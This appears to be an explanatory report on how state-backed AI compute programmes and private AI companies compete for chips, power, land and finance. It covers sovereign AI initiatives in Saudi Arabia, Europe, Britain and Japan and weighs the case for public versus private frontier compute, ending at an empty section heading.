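# Competition for land, power and chips between AI companies and state-backed AI compute programmes

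## What state-backed AI compute programmes are and what a data centre needs

Companies train and run large AI models in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) and the electrical supply and cooling they need. Compute is the processing capacity these data centres provide. Most of it belongs to the hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle), according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip ownership. In recent years governments have also set out to acquire compute. In a state-backed AI compute programme, a government owns compute, funds it, buys it in advance or builds it through a company it controls.

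Few governments have their own chip supply. According to The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*, Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for about 90% of all commercially available AI chips and has a central role in nearly all national projects. A ministry planning a national data centre and a company planning a commercial one therefore tend to order from the same supplier. Within one country, they also look for the same grid connections and large plots of land. How much they compete depends partly on what the government actually does.

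### Five forms of state involvement

The oldest form is the public supercomputer, which a government pays for and places in a public laboratory. In October 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced seven new systems for security, science and energy research at Argonne and Los Alamos, two US Department of Energy national laboratories.

A government can also leave the building to others and act as an anchor customer, promising to buy a large share of a data centre's output before construction. This helps the developer raise money, because lenders typically want a long-term purchase guarantee before they finance a data centre, as Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The IndiaAI Mission comes closest to this form, but it is a loose fit because it works through many suppliers, while an anchor customer in the strict sense underwrites one facility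 that does not yet exist. The mission has 34,381 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) spread across 14 cloud providers, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026).

Saudi Arabia has gone further and set up a state-owned AI company. Humain, launched in May 2025, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, with Aramco, the national oil company, taking a minority stake. It builds data centres, develops models and sells cloud services, and it looks for tenants abroad much as a private developer would.

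A sovereign wealth fund's stake in someone else's project differs from a state-backed compute programme, even though a sovereign wealth fund also owns Humain. SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026) lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as the companies that announced Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre venture, in January 2025. The investing state gets a share in the venture, but the compute is in another country and serves a private developer.

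The remaining form, privileged access to land or power for private firms, may cost a treasury very little. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes one example, Britain's AI Growth Zones, which aim to speed up permits for data centres on chosen sites. This report includes such access because it determines who can build, although a strict definition of a compute programme would exclude it, since the state neither owns nor buys anything. Kress told investors that a country can hand land and power to a local cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler".

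### Host, owner, operator and user

"A Saudi data centre" can mean a data centre in Saudi Arabia, one that a Saudi company owns or operates, or one that Saudis use. The host country supplies the territory, the law and usually the electricity. The building and the chips can have different owners. The operator runs the facility or sells its cloud services. The user trains or runs models on the chips.

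Several companies split these roles at a campus now under construction at Oxagon, the industrial district of the Saudi development Neom. The state company Humain is developing the campus with DataVolt, a digital infrastructure firm that will own and operate it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Nebius, which rents out AI computing, has signed a preliminary framework to take up to 50 megawatts (MW) of the initial 100 MW. The users of that capacity would mostly be Nebius's customers.

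The company that buys chips is also not always the one that uses them. Humain, a Saudi state company, expanded its Nvidia order in October 2026 to as much as 84 MW of equipment. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of the new capacity is for an unnamed US customer. About 60% of the order, measured by power, would therefore supply compute to an American customer rather than divert it from American firms.

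Statistics on compute usually track only one role, such as the owner. Epoch AI assigns rented capacity to the cloud company that rents it out, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the compute they use, look small in its ownership figures. Those figures also do not record which country the chips are in. Their "China" category covers companies based in China, regardless of who owns those companies.

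### What a data centre needs, and how long each part takes

Data centre builders compete for chips, power, sites, cooling, money and staff. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), operators can deploy computing equipment relatively fast, but power grids, substations, cooling systems and permits take much longer.

For chips, most of the wait comes before delivery. In August 2026 Nvidia's customers were forecasting enough demand to double its sales the following year. The company expected to grow by only about 70% because it could not make more, and it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until its fiscal year 2028 ends in January 2028. Deliveries of large orders are therefore spread over months or years. Amazon's cloud division is taking an extra 2 million GPUs over roughly two years. Humain's smaller order has one batch due in the quarter of its announcement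 and a larger one from mid-2027, some eight months later. Buyers in the Gulf also need an American export licence. Installation after delivery is quick. Epoch AI estimates that it takes weeks or months. Nvidia says hyperscalers take about one month to put its newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is half the time the previous generation took, but hyperscalers are the most practised customers, so a first-time national operator will probably need longer.

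According to the World Economic Forum, a single AI training facility may need a site of at least 200 acres (about 80 hectares) with high-capacity power and fibre, which rules out most land near cities. The Oxagon campus gives a rough idea of building time. Work on the ground began in September 2026, and the developers expect capacity to phase in from the last quarter of 2027, at least thirteen months later. This is the planned schedule, and it excludes any time the partners spent securing land and power beforehand.

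Power is usually the harder part of that preparation. A data centre draws it around the clock, and the local grid needs both the generation and the substations to deliver it. Waiting times vary so much between regions that a single typical figure would mislead. According to Cruzes, though, chips that arrive before the power and cooling are ready generally sit idle. This gives governments some leverage, because the chips come from a supplier abroad, but the slow inputs, above all land, permits and grid capacity, come from the host country and often from its public authorities.

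Data centres used to cool their servers by moving air through the room. Air stops being practical once a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts (kW), and the newest AI racks draw far more. According to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026), Noetra, a state-backed Japanese company, is building a 140-megawatt facility with 382 Nvidia racks of 72 GPUs each. That is about 366 kW a rack. Even if half of that went to overheads elsewhere in the building, each rack would still draw about six times the upper limit for air cooling. Racks like these need liquid cooling, and the amount of water it uses depends heavily on the design. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 older GPUs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and estimated that it would use 34.3 million litres of water a year with evaporative cooling,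 but 0.57 million if the operator immersed the servers in fluid. A water permit can therefore delay a project in a dry country, but a builder can avoid most of the problem by choosing a design that uses less water.

Financing has no standard lead time, but it determines when everything else can start. Nvidia puts its potential revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) of Vera Rubin equipment, up from $25 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell, and about $18 billion for Hopper before it. At that rate, the 70 MW of Vera Rubin systems in Humain's order would cost about $2.8 billion, before land, buildings and power. Few owners can pay that much from their own funds, which is why anchor customers matter. Humain has said it will sign customers before it builds and use their contracts to attract outside finance. Nvidia has begun to support smaller cloud companies itself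 by committing to pay for part of a facility's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, in exchange for a share of the rental revenue above the guaranteed amount.

A data centre needs few people for its size once it is running. According to Syed and colleagues, a $300 million American government investment in the company Africa Data Centres produced 31.3 MW of capacity and roughly 100 direct jobs. But people who have designed, wired and run such facilities before are hard to find, and every other builder also wants them. Nvidia sells reference designs that it says help cloud companies open faster, and these presumably make up for some missing experience.

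### From chips to megawatts

Governments tend to announce compute programmes in chips, while grid companies plan in megawatts, so comparing programmes requires converting chips to power. An Nvidia server with eight Hopper-generation H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip including the server's processors, memory and fans. A cluster of 1,024 such chips needs 1.31 MW for its computers. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, which is total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. At a ratio of 1.2, which is good for a new hyperscale site, the cluster needs 1.57 MW. At 1.8, which is typical of ordinary company facilities in hot climates, it needs 2.35 MW. The same chips can therefore require from 1.5 to 2.3 kW each, depending on the building.

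Newer chips draw more. Dividing announced power by announced chips for six projects gives the following rates.

| Project | Chips | Power | Power per chip | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, full plan | 2.5 million Nvidia chips | 5 GW | 2.0 kW | Syed and colleagues |
| Humain, first batch | 6,000 Blackwell | 14 MW | 2.3 kW | EnterpriseAM |
| Portsmouth campus, for OpenAI | 1.5 million Nvidia chips | 4.25 GW | 2.8 kW | Nvidia |
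| Mistral, near Paris | 13,800 Blackwell | 44 MW | 3.2 kW | SiliconANGLE |
| Humain, second batch | 21,000 Vera Rubin | 70 MW | 3.3 kW | EnterpriseAM |
| Noetra, Japan | 27,500 Vera Rubin | 140 MW | 5.1 kW | James |

At Humain's Vera Rubin rate of 3.3 kW per chip, 300,000 chips need about 1 GW. That is a reasonable planning figure, but the rates in the table give a range from 0.6 GW to 1.5 GW. The chip generation explains only part of this spread, since Humain and Noetra both use Vera Rubin chips, yet the power per chip is 50% higher for one than for the other. The announcements probably measure different things, such as the power for the computers alone, for the whole building, or for the site including capacity reserved for later growth.

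A one-gigawatt data centre campus running at full power for a year would use about 8.8 terawatt hours of electricity. That is roughly 2% of what all the world's data centres used in 2024, which the International Energy Agency estimated at about 415 terawatt hours, according to the World Economic Forum.

The amount of computing a megawatt supports depends on the chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a megawatt installed in 2027 supports more computing than one installed in 2023. Epoch AI accounts for this by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

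### How "sovereign AI" became a policy aim and a sales category

Governments usually describe their compute programmes as "sovereign AI", a phrase that Nvidia, which sells the chips, did much to popularise. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, cited sovereign AI as a source of demand on an earnings call in November 2023, VentureBeat reports. In February 2024 he told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. The UAE's AI minister, on stage with him, agreed completely, according to Nvidia's own write-up (Caulfield, *NVIDIA CEO*). Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, which Nvidia published later that month, defines the term as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. By May, the company was presenting sovereign AI to investors as a "multibillion dollar" line of business,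 as DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) notes.

Governments had their own reasons, apart from Nvidia's marketing, to worry about dependence on foreign technology, and export controls and sanctions gave them more. In November 2025, a Berlin summit led by the French and German leaders produced a joint declaration on digital sovereignty. Nvidia linked this worry to a product. The company has since softened its slogan in at least one place. The current version of its Dubai write-up is titled "Every Country Needs AI" and no longer contains the word "sovereign", although Nvidia executives still use the term with investors.

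There is no agreed standard for what makes a project "sovereign AI". Syed and colleagues define sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law with enough operational autonomy. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it, and a country can have either without the other. The World Economic Forum treats full self-sufficiency as unrealistic for most economies and places national strategies on a spectrum from shared infrastructure with trusted partners to extensive domestic ownership. Almost any project qualifies on a spectrum that wide. Mistral, a private French developer, financed its "sovereign" data centre near Paris with $830 million of bank debt. Global AI, an American company that advertises itself as a provider of sovereign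 AI infrastructure, formed a partnership with Humain to build data centres in the United States (Global AI, 2025).

The sales figures are vague in the same way. Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue more than tripled in the year to its August 2026 report, and PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reported another year-on-year tripling in November. But Nvidia includes these sales in a broader segment that also covers AI cloud companies and ordinary businesses. Fortune (2026) put that segment at $40.3 billion for the August quarter. Kress described the sovereign business as running "primarily through the regional neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Epoch AI likewise judges that companies, not states, own most sovereign AI projects, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. The growth in sovereign AI revenue is therefore good evidence that governments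 are encouraging domestic compute, but only weak evidence that they own more of it.

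## The case for compute that a state owns or directs

Supporters of state-backed compute make four arguments for it: security of supply, access for small users, public purposes and bargaining power. Official documents often group these under the word "sovereignty", but the arguments support quite different programmes. A government worried about being cut off by a foreign country needs chips and operators that no foreign authority can direct, while one that wants to help start-ups can rent capacity from almost anyone.

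### Security of supply

The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, notes that three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. The Commission fears that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could interrupt services, including those used for emergency management and disaster response.

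Nine days later, a US government export control directive barred all foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two and a half weeks later. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

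The episode is good evidence that Washington can cut off foreign users overnight, but weaker evidence for state-owned compute, because users lost access to two models rather than to computing capacity. Anthropic kept the models' weights (the trained parameters needed to run them), so a European government data centre could not have kept the models running. Domestic compute helps in such a case only if the country also has a capable model that it may legally run.

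The argument also assumes that an interruption would do serious damage before users could switch. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen thinks it could, because so much of the economy now depends on AI. The June interruption was a weak test of this, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

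A domestic facility with a domestic operator and imported chips could probably keep running through an interruption of a few weeks, because an export ban stops new deliveries more easily than it stops installed machines. Over several years, the operator would need replacement chips and software updates, and therefore a chip supplier that the government imposing the ban could not restrict. The facility also has to be built before the crisis. Cruzes points out that training runs are hard to relocate because they synchronise thousands of chips within strict time limits.

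A machine used only for training would not be enough either. In *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, Saari and Wu (2026) describe "handover blindness", in which developers train models on European public supercomputers such as Leonardo and LUMI, then hand them to American hyperscalers for inference, the everyday running of a finished model. A foreign order could still stop the service that people use. A programme meant to secure supply therefore needs inference capacity, an independent operator and, for long interruptions, independent chips.

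Gulf companies that make this argument put more weight on confidentiality. Aleria grew out of International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate whose chairman is also the emirate's deputy ruler. Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, told The National that "intelligence in the cloud … is the intelligence of somebody else". He says only about 30% of uses, such as health care, finance and government, need sovereignty. But Aleria buys its chips from Nvidia and is deploying 8,640 of them in the United States, where American authorities can reach them more easily than in Abu Dhabi. The argument applies better to the systems Aleria is due to receive in the UAE.

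### Access for researchers and small firms

Large AI companies reserve GPUs years ahead, and everyone else competes for what remains. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion article by an employee of the compute vendor io.net, gives examples from 2026. Rental prices for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, raised its prices and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Another provider delayed the start of a contract it had signed with a start-up by three months, to serve a larger client that had offered triple the price.

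Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which offers start-ups free time on public supercomputers, received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. That is about 7,600 GPUs running for a full year, or a little over a fifth of the IndiaAI Mission's pool. The figure probably overstates unmet demand, since people ask for more computing time when it is free. The contract terms look like a clearer problem, because a company that needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks has little use for a three-year commitment.

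A government can fix this without owning any chips. It can sign the three-year contract itself and let researchers and start-ups use the capacity by the week, or it can give them vouchers for commercial clouds. The IndiaAI Mission already works through private providers.

The argument does require that officials can choose users better than an auction would. This is hard to show, but auctions are flawed too, because a firm's bid depends on how much capital it has raised as well as on how useful its project is, and most university researchers can hardly bid at all. The government's rental also displaces another customer unless the provider has idle capacity. TechRadar cites an analysis of around 23,000 cloud clusters that found average GPU utilisation of only 5%. That seems too low for the big training clusters, but if it is roughly right for ordinary corporate customers, better sharing might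 help small firms more quickly than new data centres would.

### Public purposes the market underfunds

Companies have little reason to fund uses of compute that benefit people who will never pay for it. Dawn, a public supercomputer in Cambridge, supports more than 350 projects, including work on personalised cancer vaccines and climate models for extreme weather, according to Wired-Gov. UKRI, the British research funder, expects more public compute to improve energy supply and public services too. The Commission also cites secure computing for defence models, which governments would have to commission anyway.

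The number of projects shows that researchers use Dawn, but not how much of the work would have happened without it. Pharmaceutical companies also pay for vaccine research. The case for state compute is strongest for work with no likely buyer, such as climate modelling.

The case for research compute supports a public supercomputer, or grants that researchers can spend on commercial compute. Research rarely needs frontier compute or a domestic chip supplier and can often use older chips, although sensitive health data may have to stay in the country. Saari and Wu recommend that governments buy slightly behind the leading edge, which they expect to save substantial money. This would also reduce direct competition with private developers for the newest chips. Leandri disagrees, arguing that running the best model requires the best GPU. He is probably right about a national rival to commercial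 AI services, which Aleria wants to build, but a climate research group doesn't need to run models as good as OpenAI's.

### Bargaining power with foreign suppliers

The British government made this argument most openly. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told a defence think tank in April 2026 that a country that wants leverage has to be "an indispensable partner", according to Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026). She said five companies controlled 70% of global AI compute, up from around 60% a year earlier. In June Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a sovereign compute strategy to support British start-ups, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The government's accompanying *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) argues that market forces alone are unlikely to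 turn British strengths in chip design into large companies. Starmer's government has since left office and its technology department no longer exists, so these documents may not bind its successor.

A state can get leverage by owning something that foreign suppliers need, or by being a customer they do not want to lose. Kendall's speech relies mainly on the first kind of leverage, so it supports investment in a few technologies more than it supports data centres. By contrast, according to The Decoder, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute wants Europe to secure access to American models through contracts, tie those contracts to data centre investment and back them with credible trade threats. Under that approach, a country's sites and grid capacity are worth more in negotiations than as inputs to a state facility.

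A state's leverage as a customer depends heavily on the seller. The British plan sets aside £400 million (roughly $550 million) for specialised chips. Nvidia sold $40.3 billion in a single quarter in the segment that includes its sovereign customers, and it has more orders than it can fill, so a threat to buy elsewhere would have little effect. The state would have far more leverage over a start-up. The plan includes a £150 million commitment to buy novel chips for inference. Two of the British firms that might compete for such orders, Fractile and Olix, have raised a little over £320 million between them, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. An order of that size could decide whether such a company survives, and a surviving competitor might eventually push Nvidia to offer better terms.

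The bargaining-power argument supports advance purchases from new chip companies and joint purchasing by several governments. Saari and Wu want a central platform that pools European supply and demand, and the Commission proposes common procurement. A national data centre filled with Nvidia chips adds little bargaining power and may reduce it, because the operator's software and staff depend on one supplier.

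### Buying cloud services instead

A sceptic can reply that governments do not build their own cars or write their own word processors, and that they could buy cloud services too. This argument is largely correct for access to compute, and it mostly holds for public purposes as well.

The Commission largely concedes the point, even for security of supply. Its draft law sorts cloud services into four assurance levels and requires public bodies to match each use to a level. The table takes its requirements and shares from Mondaq, except the share for level 3, which comes from digital-magazin's *Cloud* (2026).

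| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of public-sector workloads | Can an American hyperscaler qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | All operating staff in the EU, with protection from foreign sanctions and data demands | 20% | Possibly, if it separates its European operations |
| 3 | EU ownership and control | 9% | Only through a joint venture with an EU partner |
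| 4 | No foreign control, including over software | 1% | No |

These shares are working assumptions and cover all public-sector cloud use, not just AI. Still, they imply that about 70% of that use can stay with American providers on ordinary terms.

For the rest, the Commission replies that a contract cannot protect a customer from the provider's own government. Anthropic's customers had contracts in June, but Anthropic still had to comply. The CLOUD Act, a US law, also lets US authorities demand data from companies under US control, wherever they store it. An uptime guarantee in the contract offers little protection against either.

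But this only shows that governments should choose their cloud provider carefully. At levels 3 and 4 a public body would still buy a cloud service, but from a European company. To justify state ownership or finance, supporters need to show that independent providers will not survive on ordinary sales. Saari and Wu offer some evidence for this in a study of 19 European AI cloud providers. They concluded that demand from the public sector and regulated industries is too small to cover the cost of AI hardware, which has to run almost constantly to pay for itself. Many of the largest neoclouds therefore depend on overflow work from the hyperscalers they are supposed to replace. A government that wants an independent provider may have to act as its anchor customer, and it should expect to pay more than the hyperscalers charge.

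### Full control or managed dependence

Supporters of state-backed compute disagree about how much foreign technology to accept. After the June cut-off, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers, because companies may stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

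Röttger thinks this cannot work, because Europe will not be able to match models like Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Geiping, Mistral, the leading French developer, has "fallen far behind" in two years, and Europe lacks large data centres and power generation. The British plan rejects copying whole supply chains and prefers to work with trusted partners. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took a similar position in September 2026, when, according to *Cloud*, she said that Europe needs its own compute, above all for national security, but does not have to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it.

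Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion want public procurement to build up an open-source European alternative. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), they argue that the draft law is more likely to preserve the status quo. Other critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

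On chips, managed dependence is the stronger position for now, if only because the companies that promise full control, such as Aleria, also buy from Nvidia. But it has a weakness that its supporters rarely discuss. Using several suppliers protects a country from one government's decision only if the suppliers answer to different governments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all under US jurisdiction. The same is true of most alternatives to Nvidia that Saari and Wu list, including AMD, Google's TPUs and Cerebras. Switching among these suppliers may lower prices, but a single US government order could cut off supply from all of them.

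### Facts the case depends on

Much of this case rests on factual claims that its supporters assume more often than they demonstrate:

- Foreign governments would restrict compute that is already in use, as the United States did with models in June. If they only ever limit new chip sales, a modest stock of installed machines gives most of the protection.
- The state really controls what it pays for. American firms operate much of the capacity outside the United States, and a programme that hires one of them gains little security.
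- Large buyers are displacing small ones because chips or power are scarce. If the trouble is mainly contract length and idle machines, governments should rent and share capacity before they build any.
- Public bodies can build, staff and fill a facility before its chips are out of date.
- Foreign suppliers need something the state has. For Nvidia that is unlikely to be the money, so sites and electricity are the more plausible candidates.

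## The case for leaving frontier compute to private developers

The case for private building can allow for some public computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made a lot of sense if the government itself got the benefit, according to PC Gamer. The objection is to governments owning or subsidising frontier compute, the largest pools of AI chips, because a mistake there costs billions and the chips lose value while officials correct it.

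### Customers as a test of demand

A private developer has to find customers, or persuade investors that customers will come, before it can pay for a data centre. In the United States this requirement has mostly led to more building. Fortune (2026) puts OpenAI's planned Stargate capacity at nearly 7 GW as of September 2025. The company has since added more than 1 GW in Michigan, 3.2 GW in Georgia and about 8 GW in Ohio. Sachin Katti, who oversees OpenAI's compute, said the company "should have bought a lot more".

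The same test stops projects. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a site in Loughton, Essex, where the British neocloud Nscale had planned to run 23,040 Nvidia chips for it. The investment minister had written to the district council urging approval, which the council gave, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). But grid officials did not expect to supply the electricity until the 2030s. TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* attributes the withdrawal to this delay, although Microsoft has given no reason.

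OpenAI had already paused Stargate UK, a plan for 8,000 GPUs in north-east England that could have grown to 31,000, citing regulation and energy costs. British industry pays roughly four times as much for electricity as American industry, according to *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* (Constantin, 2026). A government that owned the Loughton site would probably have found it harder to leave, especially after a prime minister had publicly welcomed the investment.

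Revenue is a weaker test than this suggests, because most of the spending comes first. In November 2025 OpenAI expected to reach a little over $20 billion in annualised revenue, while its infrastructure commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. That averages $175 billion a year. For the whole industry, TechRadar cites estimates that AI would need to bring in $2.5 trillion a year to justify the investment, compared with $150 billion to $250 billion now. At this scale the market tests investors' forecasts, which can change quickly. OpenAI paused its British project while it was reining in its spending plans before a stock market listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Four months later Katti said that OpenAI had bought too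 little. Still, investors can usually pull their money out of a bad project faster than a ministry can.

### Doubts about demand for Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's AI gigafactories are the clearest case of a public programme that may lack customers. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven of them, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Public bodies would provide about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but firm commitments totalled only about €1 billion, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

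Hess and Sieker (2025) find in *Built for Purpose* that clusters of this size elsewhere usually have a frontier developer as anchor customer. By October 2025, developers worldwide had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. American companies had trained 28 of them, and Mistral had trained two, the only European ones. Hess and Sieker therefore call an anchor customer for the gigafactories "highly improbable". Mistral has also financed its own data centre near Paris, which makes it a less likely tenant.

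The alternative is to serve many smaller clients. Hess and Sieker say a typical job from a company, start-up or university needs between one GPU and a few tens, for a few hours to a few days. If the average job used 20 GPUs, one gigafactory would need about 5,000 jobs running at once, and seven would need about 35,000. Private neoclouds would compete for the same clients, but Hess and Sieker think gigafactories could still attract clients by offering help with getting started, ready-made software and continuing support. They want bidders to show projected workloads and user commitments before receiving public money.

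Their analysis predates the rise in GPU rental prices in 2026, and a gigafactory that opened today would probably find tenants. But they might be the wrong tenants, because a half-empty gigafactory would be under pressure to take overflow work from American hyperscalers, as many of the largest European neoclouds do. Private investors must put up two-thirds of the money, which gives some protection because they can refuse if they see no customers. This test is weaker than the one a fully private project faces, because the subsidy is meant to make investors accept sites they would otherwise turn down.

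### Who pays when a project fails

Altman's November post also said that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and that if one company fails, others "will do good work". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made the same argument that day. According to *Sam Altman says he doesn't want the government to bail out OpenAI*, Sacks wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Taxpayers, however, will already have paid for a national programme if it fails.

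Both men were responding to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who had said a day earlier that the company hoped the federal government would help guarantee the financing of its chips. She then withdrew the word "backstop". Altman said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip plants, according to The Star's *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). But Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* points out that OpenAI had also submitted a policy document asking for wider federal support for AI infrastructure. Critics add that private builders receive tax relief and, in some places, leases on public land. Saari and Wu also criticise the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, for financing a hyperscaler's project in Italy while the EU was trying to reduce its dependence on hyperscalers.

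Who bears the loss also depends on who builds. Hyperscalers fund most of their construction from existing profits, so their shareholders carry the risk. European neoclouds mostly borrow against their GPUs, which exposes their lenders. Saari and Wu expect many neoclouds to merge or disappear, with perhaps only a handful surviving. Economists may see this as healthy discipline, but a hospital or ministry that relies on a company that disappears would have to find another supplier.

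Sacks's argument works best if the companies fail one at a time. But they buy from the same chip supplier and have large contracts with one another, including a $300 billion partnership between OpenAI and Oracle, so one failure could spread. Five developers had trained 25 of the 36 large models that Hess and Sieker counted, and a few hyperscalers own most of the chips. If governments decide that any of these companies is too important to lose, a promise not to rescue them will be hard to keep. The case for private development is therefore much weaker for the collapse of a company the size of OpenAI than for the failure of an ordinary data centre.

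### What a two-year delay costs

Chips lose value even when nobody uses them, because newer chips do more for the same money. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which compounds to a factor of about 2.2 over two years. Suppose a buyer orders $1 billion of chips at 2023 prices, and they go into service two years late, in 2025. A competitor who waited until 2025 would pay about $450 million for equal capacity.

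| Assumption about performance per dollar | Gain over two years | Cost of equal capacity in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of Epoch AI's range, 36% a year | 1.8 times | $540 million |
| Central estimate, 49% a year | 2.2 times | $450 million |
| High end of the range, 66% a year | 2.8 times | $360 million |
| Average purchases in 2023 and in 2025 | 2.3 times | $430 million |

The timing of a delay matters as much as its length. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, so a one-year delay across that change would have sacrificed almost as much improvement as a two-year delay at the average rate.

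These figures cover only the chips and use their theoretical peak speed. The building and grid connection do not get cheaper in the same way, so a complete data centre loses a smaller percentage of its value. Scarcity also supports the price of older chips. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a much smaller drop than the improvement in newer chips would imply.

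Software pushes prices down faster still. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. Part of that fall comes from better hardware, so multiplying the two rates would double-count it. Better models also run on old chips, which helps a late facility serve more users. But a business plan based on prices from two years earlier would greatly overestimate what the facility could charge.

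All this counts against slow building by any owner, public or private. A government can avoid most of the loss by ordering chips only once the power is nearly ready, or by signing contracts that let it switch to the newest chips. Nscale originally planned to have chips running at its private Loughton site by the end of 2026, years before the grid could supply them. The argument favours private developers only if they build faster than governments or abandon delayed sites sooner.

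### Why large fleets can be fuller

A cluster has to be large enough for busy periods, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Sharing one fleet among many users reduces this waste because their busy periods rarely coincide. Suppose 25 countries each need 1,000 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation (the typical swing around the average) of 400. If each country builds for two standard deviations above its average, it needs 1,800 GPUs. The 25 clusters then have 45,000 GPUs in total, of which 56% are in use on average.

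In a shared fleet, the swings partly cancel out. If the countries' needs are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 400 multiplied by the square root of 25, or 2,000 GPUs. The same safety margin then requires 29,000 GPUs instead of 45,000, and average use rises to 86%, which could decide whether a project makes money.

Large private owners can also adapt more easily to changes in demand. Google and Meta develop their own models, so they can use a cluster themselves or rent it out, as Hess and Sieker note. A national facility restricted to domestic researchers has fewer ways to use spare capacity.

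Pooling saves less in practice than in the example. If every country wants more compute as soon as a new kind of model appears, their busy periods coincide and pooling saves little. Data that has to stay in one country can't be sent to wherever chips are free. Private ownership doesn't guarantee full use either, if the very low utilisation estimate for cloud clusters is even roughly right. The benefit comes from sharing, which governments could also arrange among themselves. The fleet argument is therefore a good reason not to build 25 small national clusters, but a weaker reason not to build a large facility that several states share.

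### Permits and grid connections instead of chips

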